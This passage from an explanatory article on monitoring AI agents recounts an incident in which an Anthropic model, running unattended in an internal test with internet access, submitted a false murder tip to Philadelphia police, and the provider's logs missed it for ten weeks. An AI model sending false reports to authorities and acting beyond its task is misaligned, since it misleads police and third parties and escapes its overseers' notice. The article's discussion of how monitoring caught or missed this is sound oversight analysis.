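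The tip did little damage. The police system marked it as spam, and no detective followed it up. Anthropic says all the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. The police were more critical of the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

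Anthropic had almost every advantage that an analyst lacks when looking at a customer's agent. It had designed the test, ran the model, knew what the agent was supposed to be doing, and could read the logs without a customer's permission. The agent was unattended rather than abandoned, because its operator was Anthropic itself and was easy to reach, but for ten weeks that made no difference to the people responsible for the police website.

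One incident can't show how often a provider misses things in its logs, and this one may have been unusually hard to spot. A short, polite message on a web form looks much like the harmless tasks the test was meant to produce. Anthropic still responded to the delay by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

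In the same incident, the police department's email about the tip went to spam, and a provider's email to a customer can end up there too. An analyst who gets no reply therefore can't tell from the silence alone whether the operator has left or never saw the message.

Searching for abandoned agents should be easier in one respect, because the provider can specify in advance what it is looking for. An engineer might need an afternoon to write a query for accounts with a month of 404 errors. Someone would then have to run it every month and deal with the replies.
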